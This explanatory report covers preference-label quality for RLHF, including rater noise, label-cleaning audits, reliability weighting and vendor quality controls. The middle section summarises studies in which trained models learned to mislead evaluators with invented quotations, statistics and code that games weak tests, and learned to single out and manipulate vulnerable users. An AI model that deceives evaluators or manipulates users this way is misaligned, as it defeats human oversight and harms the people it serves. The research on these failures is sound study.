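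| How often careful raters reject the assertive answer | Share of susceptible raters at which it draws level |
|---|---|
| 90% | 50% |
| 70% | 33% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 55% | 11% |
| 50% | 0% |

Prompts that few raters understand belong near the bottom of the table, because even careful raters have no reason to object to a fault they can't see. A reward model can also apply what it learns from one kind of pair to another. If it learns from pairs of correct answers to add 0.49 for an assertive tone, it may add the same bonus to a confident wrong answer. The wrong answer would then score higher wherever the model would otherwise favour the correct one by less than 0.49.

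The shares in these examples are invented because nobody has published the proportion of susceptible raters in a commercial pool. The thresholds also assume that each group behaves the same way on every pair.

### Wrong labels added on purpose

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how much labeling error training can withstand. To control the errors, the Google researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter model on real preference data and treated its scores as the truth. They had a smaller model write pairs of summaries or chatbot replies, used the large model's scores to label the better one in each pair, and then corrupted a chosen share of the labels. They trained the smaller model on these pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't require a separate reward model.

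The win rate was the share of test prompts on which the trained model's answer scored higher than the starting model's. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly with 45% of labels wrong and did harm only when the labels were completely random.

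These percentages count wrong labels, and a random click is wrong only half the time. A pool in which 20% of raters click at random therefore adds 10% wrong labels, and 90% would have to click at random to reach 45%. Gao and colleagues describe 20% to 40% of the pairs used in practice as noisy. Among the figures they cite is a finding that 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' labels on one benchmark were noisy. If that second range measures disagreement with experts, and crowdworkers and experts are equally accurate and make mistakes independently, each group is wrong only about 11% to 25% of the time. Noise at those levels did modest damage in the experiment.

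The researchers tested three kinds of noise: reversing labels at random, making mistakes more likely on close pairs, and adding a random amount to each answer's score before comparing them. All three did similar harm at the same rate, so the team concluded that the harm depends on the rate of noise and not the type. But none of the three consistently favoured confident, long or flattering answers, so the experiment is no evidence about raters who are swayed by those qualities. It is good evidence that training tolerates raters who click at random, at least for small models and this training method.

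### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied a reward with consistent flaws. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the question-answering model, they tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who mostly wrote a few simple tests.

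The team then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers, counting only cases the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Evaluators who made more mistakes after training |
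|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers after training, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct. In the first row's experiment, evaluators choosing between two options were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, compared with 50% for random guessing. The trained model supported wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics and with arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. The other model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote. In one example, the program from before training passed 58% of the full set of tests and the one from after training passed 27%, but only the later one passed the evaluator's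 own tests.

Evaluators spent at least as long on the later answers, so carelessness doesn't explain the decline. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flaws in the reward were the cause.

Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators did worse, whereas about half would have done so by chance if training had made no difference. A few gullible evaluators therefore can't explain the results, and the rest may have been lucky rather than resistant. The minority in the tone example is only one way for a reward model to go wrong, since training in this experiment exploited weaknesses that most evaluators shared.

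The study doesn't show how much damage careless raters do, because the team never compared reward models trained on careful and careless labels. The raters whose judgements shaped the reward in the first row had no time limit, so more time alone may not prevent the problem. The models had 7 billion parameters and are now old, so a developer would need to repeat the test to know how large the effect is today.

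A small group of raters can also matter when the model can infer who is judging it. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. With paid raters, the prompt usually doesn't reveal who will judge the answer, so a model trained on their labels is more likely to learn one style and use it with everybody. A fault in that style is easier to find in testing, but more people are exposed to it.

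### Checking labels against reward models

Developers can't ask people to recheck every label, so several teams have used reward models to look for bad ones. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared the labels in Anthropic's 2022 dataset with the scores of eight reward models that did well on a public benchmark. They found that 7.1% of the labels matched none of the eight models' scores, and another 18.7% matched only one to three. Together these two groups make up over 25% of all labels, including 39% of those about harmlessness and 21% of those about helpfulness.

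This is close to what Anthropic's agreement rate implies. If every pair had a right answer, and researchers and crowdworkers were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, 63% agreement would mean each was wrong about 25% of the time. The audit also provides a guess about which labels are wrong.

Yeh and colleagues had three people relabel 160 pairs, 40 from each level of agreement with the committee. The relabellers could also mark both answers as good or both as bad. Among the pairs whose original label no reward model supported, Yeh and colleagues examined those where most relabellers also rejected it, and classed 64% of these as clear mistakes. In one, the chosen answer to a question about what to buy a dog for Christmas suggested asking the dog. Even if 64% of all the pairs in that group were clear mistakes, they would make up less than 5% of the dataset.

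When the three people disagreed with one another about a pair, the researchers attributed 94% of cases to a subjective question, different criteria or different thresholds, and only 2% to mislabelling. Many harmlessness pairs contained two bad answers, and the original rater had to pick one. The "over 25%" figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often raters made mistakes.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) audited the same dataset in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, using ten reward models trained on the dataset's own labels in different random orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative on about 25% of pairs, so on balance the models scored the rejected answer higher despite being trained on the opposite label.

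The researchers then sorted a separate validation set by this average and asked GPT-4 to judge the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gap, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the most negative gap. The ranking therefore helps predict which labels another judge would dispute.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports a still higher figure for Anthropic's dataset, with 39% of the samples flagged as possibly noisy by Cleanlab, an automatic tool for finding label errors. These audits can't all be measuring the error rate of the same labels. Each counts the labels to which a particular model assigns low probability, and that probability can be just as low for an honest minority opinion as for a mistake.

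### How independent the committee is

Yeh's team argues that its eight reward models are less likely to share the dataset's errors than models trained on that dataset. But according to the paper's appendix, five of the eight had trained partly on Anthropic's labels. At least six had learned from another dataset, UltraFeedback, and seven were built on language models from the Llama or Mistral families. Because the models are so similar, their votes are much weaker evidence than votes from eight independent models would be.

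Training on a label makes a model somewhat more likely to agree with it, so when all eight models reject the label anyway, that is fairly strong evidence that it is wrong. But if raters made the same kind of mistake throughout the dataset, the models could learn the mistake and agree with the labels that contain it. The audit would then undercount these repeated errors, which do the most harm in training.

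Models trained entirely on other data could still share the raters' weaknesses. The earlier evidence on tone showed that many reward models score confident answers higher even when those answers are wrong. If a careful rater picks a hedged correct answer over a confident wrong one, a committee with that bias could flag her label as wrong and confirm the labels of raters who were misled.

Auditing a dataset with models trained on it shows the same weakness more clearly. It works when bad labels are scattered, because the models learn a pattern from the other labels, and the bad labels contradict it. In the tone example, however, 62% of the labels favour the assertive answer, so the models learn that preference. The 38% that favour the plain answer all have a negative gap. Reversing every label with a negative gap would raise support for the assertive answer from 62% to 100%.

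### Dropping, softening or reversing suspect labels

Whether a developer should drop or reverse suspect labels depends on how often they are wrong. If 84% are wrong, as GPT-4's verdicts suggest for the most negative group in the *Secrets of RLHF* audit, reversing them makes 84% of them correct, which is about as good as a decent rater's labels. If half are wrong, reversing them achieves nothing, and dropping them loses little information. If only 30% are wrong, the developer should leave them alone.

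Softening is a compromise in which the developer trains the reward model as if the chosen answer were better with probability 1 − α, rather than certainly better. Training on an ordinary label keeps widening the gap between the two answers' scores, however large it already is. With α at 0.2, training stops widening the gap when it reaches ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Setting α to 1 reverses the label. Softening suits labels that are doubtful but more likely right than wrong, and it limits the damage when the audit is mistaken.

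Wang and colleagues found that training on the 20% of pairs with the most negative gaps produced reward models that did worse than guessing on the validation set. Reversing those labels improved the results. The chat models trained with the cleaned data gave clearly less harmful answers, according to GPT-4, but their helpfulness improved less.

Yeh and colleagues compared more cleaning rules by training a chat model on each version of the dataset and scoring its answers with a ninth reward model. The chat model trained on the original labels averaged 5.30.

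| Labels treated as suspect | Score after removing them | Score after reversing them |
|---|---|---|
| Those that none of the eight reward models supports | 5.49 | 6.00 |
| Those that at most three of the eight support | 7.14 | 7.40 |
| Those that one reward model disputes | 7.22 | 6.96 |
| Those that GPT-4o disputes | 6.53 | 5.86 |
| The 10% with the lowest average gap in models trained on the same data | 5.80 | 5.41 |

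Reversing labels worked better than removing them when the committee flagged the labels, and worse otherwise. This would make sense if the labels flagged by the committee were wrong more often than those flagged by a single model. The team's method reversed the labels that no model supported, removed the harmlessness pairs with low support and kept the rest. It scored 7.32, no better than the simpler rule of reversing every label with low or no support.

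All of these scores come from another high-ranking reward model of the same general kind as the committee, so part of the increase may only mean that the cleaned data better match what such models score highly. GPT-4o also compared answers to 100 prompts, and the chat model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time, but no people judged the results. That is a serious gap for a developer worried about tone, because the reward models that cleaned the data and the one that scored the result may all favor confident answers.

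Gao's experiment also tested a different filter, which kept only pairs with a clear winner. It helped when mistakes clustered on close pairs, even though it discarded more than half of the data at one of the settings that worked well. It didn't help against labels reversed at random, because those are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. The researchers identified the clear pairs with the same model that defined the correct labels. A real developer would have to use a cruder guide, such as the raters' stated confidence.

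### Estimating each rater's reliability

Another approach is to estimate how reliable each rater is and give more weight to labels from reliable raters. In the first example, if the developer could identify the 20% of raters who click at random and give their labels a fifth of the normal weight, support for A would rise from 82% to 88%, and the fitted gap would recover from 1.52 to 2.00.

The Dawid-Skene method, from 1979, works in rounds like MACE, but it estimates a table for each rater with the probability that she gives each label for each possible true answer. It can therefore reverse the labels of a saboteur who consistently gives wrong ones, and use them to estimate the true answers.

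*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of this method to MultiPref, in which 227 raters labelled 10,461 pairs. The true label for each pair could be "A is better", "B is better" or "tie". A rater's reliability score is the average of their accuracies on these three labels, so a rater who ignores the answers scores one third, however often they choose each label. The average score was 0.65, and most raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8.

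Some raters scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. If a vendor dismissed everyone below a fixed score, it would lose some raters only because they had labelled few pairs.

The method also classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a simple average of the labels, and left those ties out of training. Among the remaining pairs, it gave more weight to those on which reliable raters agreed, but the difference is modest. With the scaling coefficient set to 1, a 3–2 split among equally reliable raters still gets nearly 60% of the weight of a unanimous vote.

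Training a Llama model on these labels with DPO raised its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. Removing the pairs on which raters had reported least confidence raised it to 45.2%, about half the gain. A Qwen model's win rate on the same benchmark fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Results on a second benchmark and with other training methods were mostly better with the reliability estimates than without them, so the method probably helps, but not by much.

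Huang and colleagues also tested the method on HelpSteer2, which has no rater identifiers. They used each label's position in the record as a stand-in for a rater and found scores from 0.48 to 0.70. The differences may reflect how the dataset's makers arranged the labels, and they can't show that one individual was more reliable than another. The team acknowledges that the substitute may add noise.

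Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, avoid the need for several labels on each pair. They study ordinary chatbot users, who are sometimes asked to choose between two answers. They draw one answer from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one, then estimate each user's attentiveness from how often she picks the stronger model's answer. Their formula for attentiveness is the one given above for random clicking, with 1 − c as the user's score.

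They also show that labels alone aren't enough to estimate how attentive a user is. If she picks the stronger model 60% of the time, she may be fully attentive and the stronger model may be better on 60% of prompts. Or it may be better on all of them, and she may be paying attention only 20% of the time and choosing at random otherwise. Both explanations predict identical data. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few tens of pairs to estimate how often the stronger model is better. With 50 pairs, however, an estimate of 60% has a standard error of seven percentage points. A user who picks the stronger model 56% of the time would get an attentiveness score of 0.6 if the true figure is 60%, but only 0.35 if it is 67%.

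Ghafouri and colleagues propose weighting raters by how consistent they are over time and across changes in wording and order. This would reduce the influence of random clickers but could make the tone problem worse. When two answers are equally correct, careful raters who have no preference repeat their earlier choice 50% of the time, while susceptible raters repeat theirs 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Weighting each group's labels by those rates would raise support for the assertive answer from 62% to 67%, and its extra reward from 0.49 to 0.69. The effect would be smaller if most repeated pairs had a clear winner, because careful raters would then usually repeat their choices too.

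### Errors that most raters share

Dawid-Skene and similar methods do no better than majority vote when most raters make the same mistake. Suppose 10% of pairs contain a confident wrong answer, 70% of raters always prefer it, the other 30% never do, and everyone is right about the remaining pairs. The method would take the majority's choice as the truth for every pair. It would score the susceptible raters at 100% and the careful ones at 90%, and so give the careful ones less weight. The table compares these methods with other ways of cleaning the data.

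| Method | Random clicks | An error that most raters share |
|---|---|---|
| Drop or soften labels that reward models dispute | Reduces their effect, mainly on clear pairs | Keeps it if the models share it, and may discard correct labels |
| Reverse disputed labels | Corrects some, mainly on clear pairs | Keeps it if the models share it, and may reverse correct labels |
| Weight raters by consistency | Reduces their effect | Keeps it, and may strengthen it |
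| Estimate reliability from agreement | Reduces their effect | Treats it as the truth |

All four methods look for labels or raters that don't fit a pattern. When most raters share an error, the error is part of the pattern, and the raters who avoided it don't fit. To correct the error, the developer needs information from outside the rater pool, such as test results, reference answers or the judgement of people who have checked the facts.

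The model of the raters can also include that information. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula for how well a rater's feedback is likely to match her true preferences, given what she knows and how she judges. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy than models built with existing methods did.

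A developer could use the paired-tone test in a similar way. If planted pairs show that an assertive tone adds 0.49 to an answer's apparent advantage, the developer can include a term for tone when fitting the reward model and leave it out when scoring new answers. This would remove a bias toward assertive answers even if every rater shared it. But it would also remove a real preference for plain, confident prose, so the developer should first check that the tone misled the raters.

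The outside check should include undisputed labels. All eight of Yeh's reward models agreed with 37% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset, which would include any errors the raters and models share. At $20 a label, having experts check 200 of these would cost $4,000. If 5% of them were wrong, the experts would find about ten mistakes that none of these cleaning methods had flagged.

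## Choosing quality controls for a data vendor: what developers report doing

Cleaning repairs a dataset after the developer has paid for it. A vendor contract can prevent some bad labels by setting rules for hiring, training, checking and paying raters. Developers have described many such controls but tested few of them, and no single control catches all four faults.

The fullest account of quality controls comes from Meta. Zhang and colleagues collected their Community Alignment dataset through an unnamed labelling vendor in two waves, in the spring and autumn of 2025. The 3,603 raters made 233,319 comparisons, choosing the best of four answers each time. An appendix describes how Meta and the vendor checked the raters' work, in enough detail to estimate what the checks could catch.

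### Screening

A hiring test can exclude people who lack the language skills or subject knowledge for a project, or who misread its instructions. The criteria for a good candidate depend on what the developer wants the labels for, and OpenAI and Anthropic used different criteria in 2022.

OpenAI wanted labels that applied its researchers' judgement, so candidates who often disagreed with the researchers were unsuitable, however carefully they read. Anthropic largely let crowdworkers "use their own intuitions", a phrase quoted in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), so there was no fixed standard to test candidates against.

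Coyne matches each kind of check to a purpose. Scoring raters against the developer's own answers suits a developer that wants raters to copy its judgement. Measuring agreement between raters suits that purpose too, as well as questions of fact, where people who know the answer should agree. Neither check is much use to a developer that wants to learn what a population prefers, because disagreement is then part of the result. A buyer who hasn't settled on a purpose can therefore pay for a strict test that removes the wrong raters.

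OpenAI's screening test selected people for agreeing with its researchers, while the published figures measure how often raters agreed with each other. The higher agreement among unscreened raters therefore doesn't prove that the test failed.

For *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind recruited people on Prolific to judge whether AI-generated images were harmful. It required fluent English, some college or technical education, and an approval rate of at least 95%. The study collected safety ratings rather than preference labels, but a vendor could apply the same requirements to either. The approval requirement excludes people whose earlier customers often rejected their work, but not people who use a chatbot skillfully enough that customers notice nothing wrong and approve the work.

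Screening also can't catch anything that changes after hiring. A rater may tire, or sell the account to someone who never took the test.

### Training and the release of each group

Training lets a vendor find misunderstandings before they reach the data. At Meta, every rater first completed ten training tasks, which were multi-turn conversations like those in the main project. Raters had instructions to use only their personal opinion and ignore what they thought the company might value. An ordinary choice can't be marked right or wrong under that rule, so Zhang and colleagues relied on two other checks.

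The first was an attention test, in which only one of the four answers was relevant to the prompt. If the prompt asked for an essay for a school science project, the other three answers might be a recipe, a joke and something about booking a Mediterranean cruise. These tests made up 9.4% of the training tasks, and Meta removed anyone who failed two or more.

The second control required raters to write a reason for every choice. Meta's auditors and the vendor's managers graded a sample of these reasons as high, medium or low quality. Raters worked in groups of 500 from a single country and language. A group could start the main collection only after it had passed at least 85% of its attention tests and at least 85% of its graded reasons were of medium or high quality.

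The rule for individuals was probably weaker than it sounds. At a rate of 9.4%, a rater doing ten tasks would meet slightly less than one attention test on average. If the tests fell at random, about 37% of raters met none, 39% met one, and 24% met two or more and so could fail twice. Someone picking at random from four answers fails three tests in four, so about 15% of such raters would have failed twice during training. The true share could be higher if one conversation contained several tests.

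The threshold for groups was more reliable, since a group of 500 would have taken about 470 tests, and luck moves a pass rate based on that many by less than two points. But if careful raters pass 97% of the tests and random clickers pass 25%, a group of 500 could still reach 85% with up to about 83 clickers, a sixth of its members.

A buyer copying this design could keep the group threshold and add ten or twenty tests per person, spread across the project. That would catch most raters who click without looking. It would do little about skimming, because raters can rule out a cruise booking at a glance. It would also do nothing about raters who use chatbots or trust a confident tone.

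### Checks during the work

As the appendix describes it, Meta used attention tests only in the training phase. Once the main collection began, it relied mostly on written reasons, which raters now had to give for 28% of their choices. A rater who worked carefully for ten tasks and then stopped reading would have been detected only through her written reasons.

Rastogi and colleagues put their checks in the main task. Each rater judged about 50 images alongside the prompts that produced them, plus five attention checks. The check images were plainly harmless, such as a photo of an Irish dog for a prompt that asked for one. These checks can't detect a rater who marks every image "not at all harmful", because that answer is correct for all five.

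The team saw this problem and flagged anyone who had chosen "not harmful" more than 35 times. They also flagged raters who finished in under 20 minutes, left fewer than two comments, contradicted themselves or did badly on the attention checks.

The 35-image flag would have caught plenty of reasonable people. Raters trained in safety policy had judged the same images earlier, and on about 76% of them no more than two of the five had answered "unsafe". A new rater who followed that majority would call about 38 of 50 images harmless and trip the flag. (The comparison is rough, because the earlier raters chose between safe, unsafe and unsure, while the new ones used a five-point scale.)

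The flags didn't remove anybody automatically. A reviewer first read each flagged rater's answers and could excuse a mistake on an attention check if the rater had chosen "unsure" or explained the answer. Thoughtful comments also counted in a rater's favour. Formulaic scores counted against them, as did a run of items finished in under 10 to 15 seconds each with an occasional long pause. Such pauses raise a rater's total time without any more reading, so a check on total time alone would miss this pattern.

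The team recruited 23 to 25 people in each of 30 demographic groups, or 690 to 750 in all, and based its main results on 637. If the checks account for the whole difference, they excluded 8% to 15% of raters. Manual review is feasible for a few hundred people, but a vendor with ten thousand raters would have to raise its thresholds or hire many reviewers.

Both projects left out checks that would suit preference data. The checks Meta lists don't include showing a rater the same pair of answers twice, or showing pairs in which one answer is subtly wrong. Repeated pairs would have suited Meta's purpose well, because they test whether a rater's opinion is stable without requiring the rater to agree with anyone else.

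### Reviewing written reasons

When raters give written reasons for their choices, developers can spot those who write nonsense or paste the same sentence every time. Meta also removed some raters because it suspected them of using AI to write their answers.

However, auditors grade the quality of the explanation. One Meta rater preferred an answer because it gave measured advice and recognised that each child develops at their own pace. No auditor could call that explanation wrong, but a chatbot could easily have written it. A rater misled by a confident tone can also give a sincere, detailed reason for choosing the wrong answer, and would probably get a high grade for it.

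Auditors could learn more from raters' written reasons by recording what each one is about. In the 2023 study of long answers, experts cited accuracy more often than crowdworkers did. If a vendor's raters rarely mention accuracy on factual prompts, the buyer has reason to suspect that they aren't checking it, even if they write well.

At Meta, the auditors read a random sample of just over 1,000 training conversations. If that was the total for all groups, it covered about 3% of the roughly 36,000 conversations the raters would have completed, and about three in four raters had no conversations audited at that stage. A sample of this size can measure a group's average but will miss most of the individuals who write badly.

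Raters had to write their reasons in English so that the vendor's managers could audit work from every country, although 66% of the comparisons were in other languages. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may have made it harder to recruit less-educated people outside English-speaking countries. People over 55 also struggled with the software and needed help by video call. Any rule that removes slow raters or clumsy writers would have disproportionately excluded the groups Meta was trying to include.

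The vendor's managers were also grading their own workforce against a threshold that they needed to meet before the main work could start. Meta's auditors also graded reasons, which helps. A buyer could go further by regrading a random share of the vendor's sample without seeing the first grades, then comparing the two sets of grades.

### Removing raters and their labels

Meta removed more than 350 raters for failing multiple checks, equal to about a tenth of the 3,603 raters in the dataset. This is one of the few removal figures that a developer has published for preference data. The actual number of bad raters may have been higher or lower, because many random clickers could have passed the training tests and some of the people removed for suspected AI use may have written their own answers.

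Zhang and colleagues don't break down the 350 raters by reason, so Meta's main problem is unclear. If most had failed attention tests, it was raters clicking without reading. If most had pasted in text, it was raters using chatbots or copying, and better attention tests wouldn't have helped.

The buyer also needs to know what happened to the labels that raters produced before they were removed. The median rater in the dataset made 67 comparisons. If 350 removed raters had each made that many, they would have produced about 23,000 labels, a tenth of the dataset. Those removed during training would have produced fewer. A contract should state whether the vendor deletes these labels, relabels them at its own cost or delivers them with a warning.

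Permanently deleting the labels also makes it harder for others to check the filtering. Rastogi and colleagues excluded the raters they judged to be poor from their main results but kept them in the published dataset. Other researchers can therefore test whether a filter finds the same people or check whether the team was too harsh, and few datasets allow either.

Removal works only on faults that differ between raters, so it can't correct an error that most of the pool shares.

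### Pay and bonuses

Meta's vendor paid raters by the hour, from $28 to $90 depending on their country and education. Hourly pay removes the direct reward for rushing, but raters are still under pressure to rush if the vendor also sets a short time limit for each task. It also gives raters a reason to leave the page open while idle.

A flat fee gives raters a reason to hurry. Rastogi and colleagues paid $22.50 for a study that took 37 minutes on average, or about $36 an hour. Someone who finished in 20 minutes earned the equivalent of $67.50 an hour. Anyone faster than that risked being flagged, which limited how much a rater could gain by hurrying.

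Bonuses let a buyer pay raters directly for care, if it can measure care. *How Humans Help LLMs* models this mathematically. In the model, a rater chooses what share η of the pairs to read properly, from 0 to 1, and picks at random on the rest. Reading takes effort, and the company can't see η, so it inspects n of her labels and bases her pay on the result.

The researchers compare two contracts. A binary contract pays one of two amounts, depending on whether the rater's score on the inspected labels reaches a threshold. A linear contract raises her pay steadily with the score. They then ask how far each leaves the company from the outcome it could reach if it saw η directly. As n grows, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to

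1/√(I · n · log n) for the binary contract

1/(I · n) for the linear contract

Here I is the Fisher information, which measures how much one inspected label reveals about the rater's care. Inspecting 100 labels instead of 25 would cut the linear contract's shortfall to about 25% of its former size and the binary contract's to about 42%. The researchers also prove that no other kind of contract can shrink the shortfall at a faster rate than the linear one.

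The advantage depends on η being adjustable. The paper extends earlier work by Frick and colleagues on agents who choose from a fixed set of effort levels, such as working or shirking. In that setting, the binary contract does better, with a shortfall that shrinks exponentially. Skimming seems closer to the adjustable case, since a rater can read a little less of each answer as the day goes on.

Suppose a vendor pays a bonus to anyone who gets at least 16 of 20 known-answer pairs right. A rater whose true accuracy is 84% misses the bonus by chance about one time in five, while one whose accuracy is 75% gets it about 41% of the time. A rater who is sure to pass also has no financial reason to read more carefully. Paying a little more for each correct answer avoids the sharp cutoff, although 20 pairs are still a noisy basis for setting pay.

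The quality of the inspected pairs matters as much as their number. For a rater who reads 80% of pairs, a pair that every reader gets right provides about four times as much information about her effort as one that careful readers get right only 84% of the time. Inspecting 25 clear pairs can therefore be as informative as inspecting about 100 difficult ones, as long as the rater can't recognise the clear ones.

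These results apply to a modeled rater whose only fault is clicking at random. Real raters can respond to a bonus in less helpful ways, depending on what the buyer rewards.

- A bonus for agreeing with colleagues pays people to guess the majority view, and raters who secretly share a chatbot would do well out of it.
- A bonus for repeating one's own choices pays anyone who adopts a simple rule, such as always taking the longer answer.
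- A bonus for correct answers pays for knowledge, but also for looking up the answer with a forbidden chatbot.

All three discourage raters from trusting a confident tone only if the scored items include confident wrong answers. A modest bonus based on a mix of checks is harder to exploit than a large bonus based on one score.

### Accepting a delivered batch

The last control is the buyer's own inspection. Suppose the contract allows 10% wrong labels. The buyer has experts check 200 random pairs with clear answers and rejects the batch if more than 30 labels are wrong. A batch with exactly 10% errors would fail about 1% of the time, and one with 20% errors would pass about 4% of the time.

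A random sample can miss a fault concentrated in one subject. If medical prompts are 5% of the batch, about ten of the 200 sampled pairs will be medical, and even a 40% error rate among them would add only about four mistakes. The buyer should draw extra pairs from subjects where errors are likely or dangerous and report each subject's error rate separately.

The buyer should also see the labels before the vendor filters them. Suppose a vendor collects five labels per pair and keeps the three that agree best, much as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3-Preference. If raters choose between only two answers, at least three of the five labels will always match, so the vendor could report 100% agreement even if every rater chose at random. NVIDIA's scale had more than two options, so three matching labels weren't guaranteed. But this filtering still raises the agreement figure, and a buyer who sees only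 the remaining labels can't tell by how much.

Some buyers respond to poor data by changing vendors. In August 2025, two months after Meta's $14 billion investment in Scale AI, TechCrunch reported in *Cracks are forming in Meta's partnership with Scale AI* that researchers in Meta's new AI unit considered Scale's data low-quality and preferred to work with its rivals Surge and Mercor. A Meta spokesperson disputed the quality problems, and Scale pointed to its earlier announcement that the two companies would do more business together.

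The report is good evidence that a customer with strong reasons to favour Scale was also using its competitors. However, it gives no error rates and does not establish that the complaints concerned preference labels rather than some other kind of data. Buyers would have a better basis for choosing between two vendors if they inspected similar batches from both in the same way.

### Which controls developers have tested

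To show that a control works, a developer has to compare raters who worked under it with similar raters who didn't. Meta's tests, audits and removals are sensible and may have improved the data a great deal, but Meta reports no such comparison, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

Giving raters better tools has stronger support, from Skywork AI's comparison of the same people working with and without them. Liu and colleagues add that people without language models did worse mainly on objective tasks, where a tool can verify the answer. They also noticed strong biases in how different language models judged answers, so if a vendor gives every rater the same model, the raters could all make the same mistake instead of different ones.

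For other controls the evidence is weaker or comes from neighbouring tasks, as with the attempts to discourage ChatGPT use in summary writing.

A vendor could fill some of these gaps cheaply. To find out whether asking for written reasons makes raters read more carefully, it could ask a random half of a group of 500 for reasons, then give everyone 20 hidden pairs with known answers. If individual raters' true accuracy varies by about ten percentage points around the average, this test would reliably detect a difference of about three points between the halves. At a dollar a label, the hidden pairs would cost $10,000.

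### What developers disclose

Coyne finds that developers often justify their choices about raters only partly or implicitly, or not at all, in their technical reports. In its comparison of open datasets, Meta notes that researchers can see which labels came from the same person in PRISM and Community Alignment, but not in Anthropic's 2022 dataset. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate the consistency of any rater in Anthropic's dataset or remove a particular rater's labels.

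Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they obtained, selected and curated their training data. Regulators can request these records, but the public gets only a summary of the training content. The required details don't include agreement between raters, removals or pay, so a developer could probably comply without calculating any of the figures a careful buyer would want. Buyers, unlike outsiders, can require those figures in the contract.

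### Figures to request from a vendor

The buyer should ask for each figure by rater, under stable anonymous identifiers, and calculated before any filtering.

| Figure | Fault it helps to reveal |
|---|---|
| Pass rate on hidden checks, month by month | Random clicking, effort that fades after training, a change in who uses the account |
| Share of choices repeated when a pair returns with the answers swapped | Random clicking, always choosing the same side |
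| Time per label, compared with other raters on the same pairs | Skimming, pasting the task into a chatbot |
| Agreement with several leading chatbots, and with colleagues once the chatbots' verdicts are accounted for | Undisclosed use of language models |
| Drop in accuracy when the wrong answer sounds surer than the right one | Favour for confident wrong answers |
| Accuracy on known-answer pairs in each technical subject, under normal time limits | Missing expertise |
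| Number of raters removed for each reason, and what happened to their labels | Bad labels left in the batch after the rater has gone |
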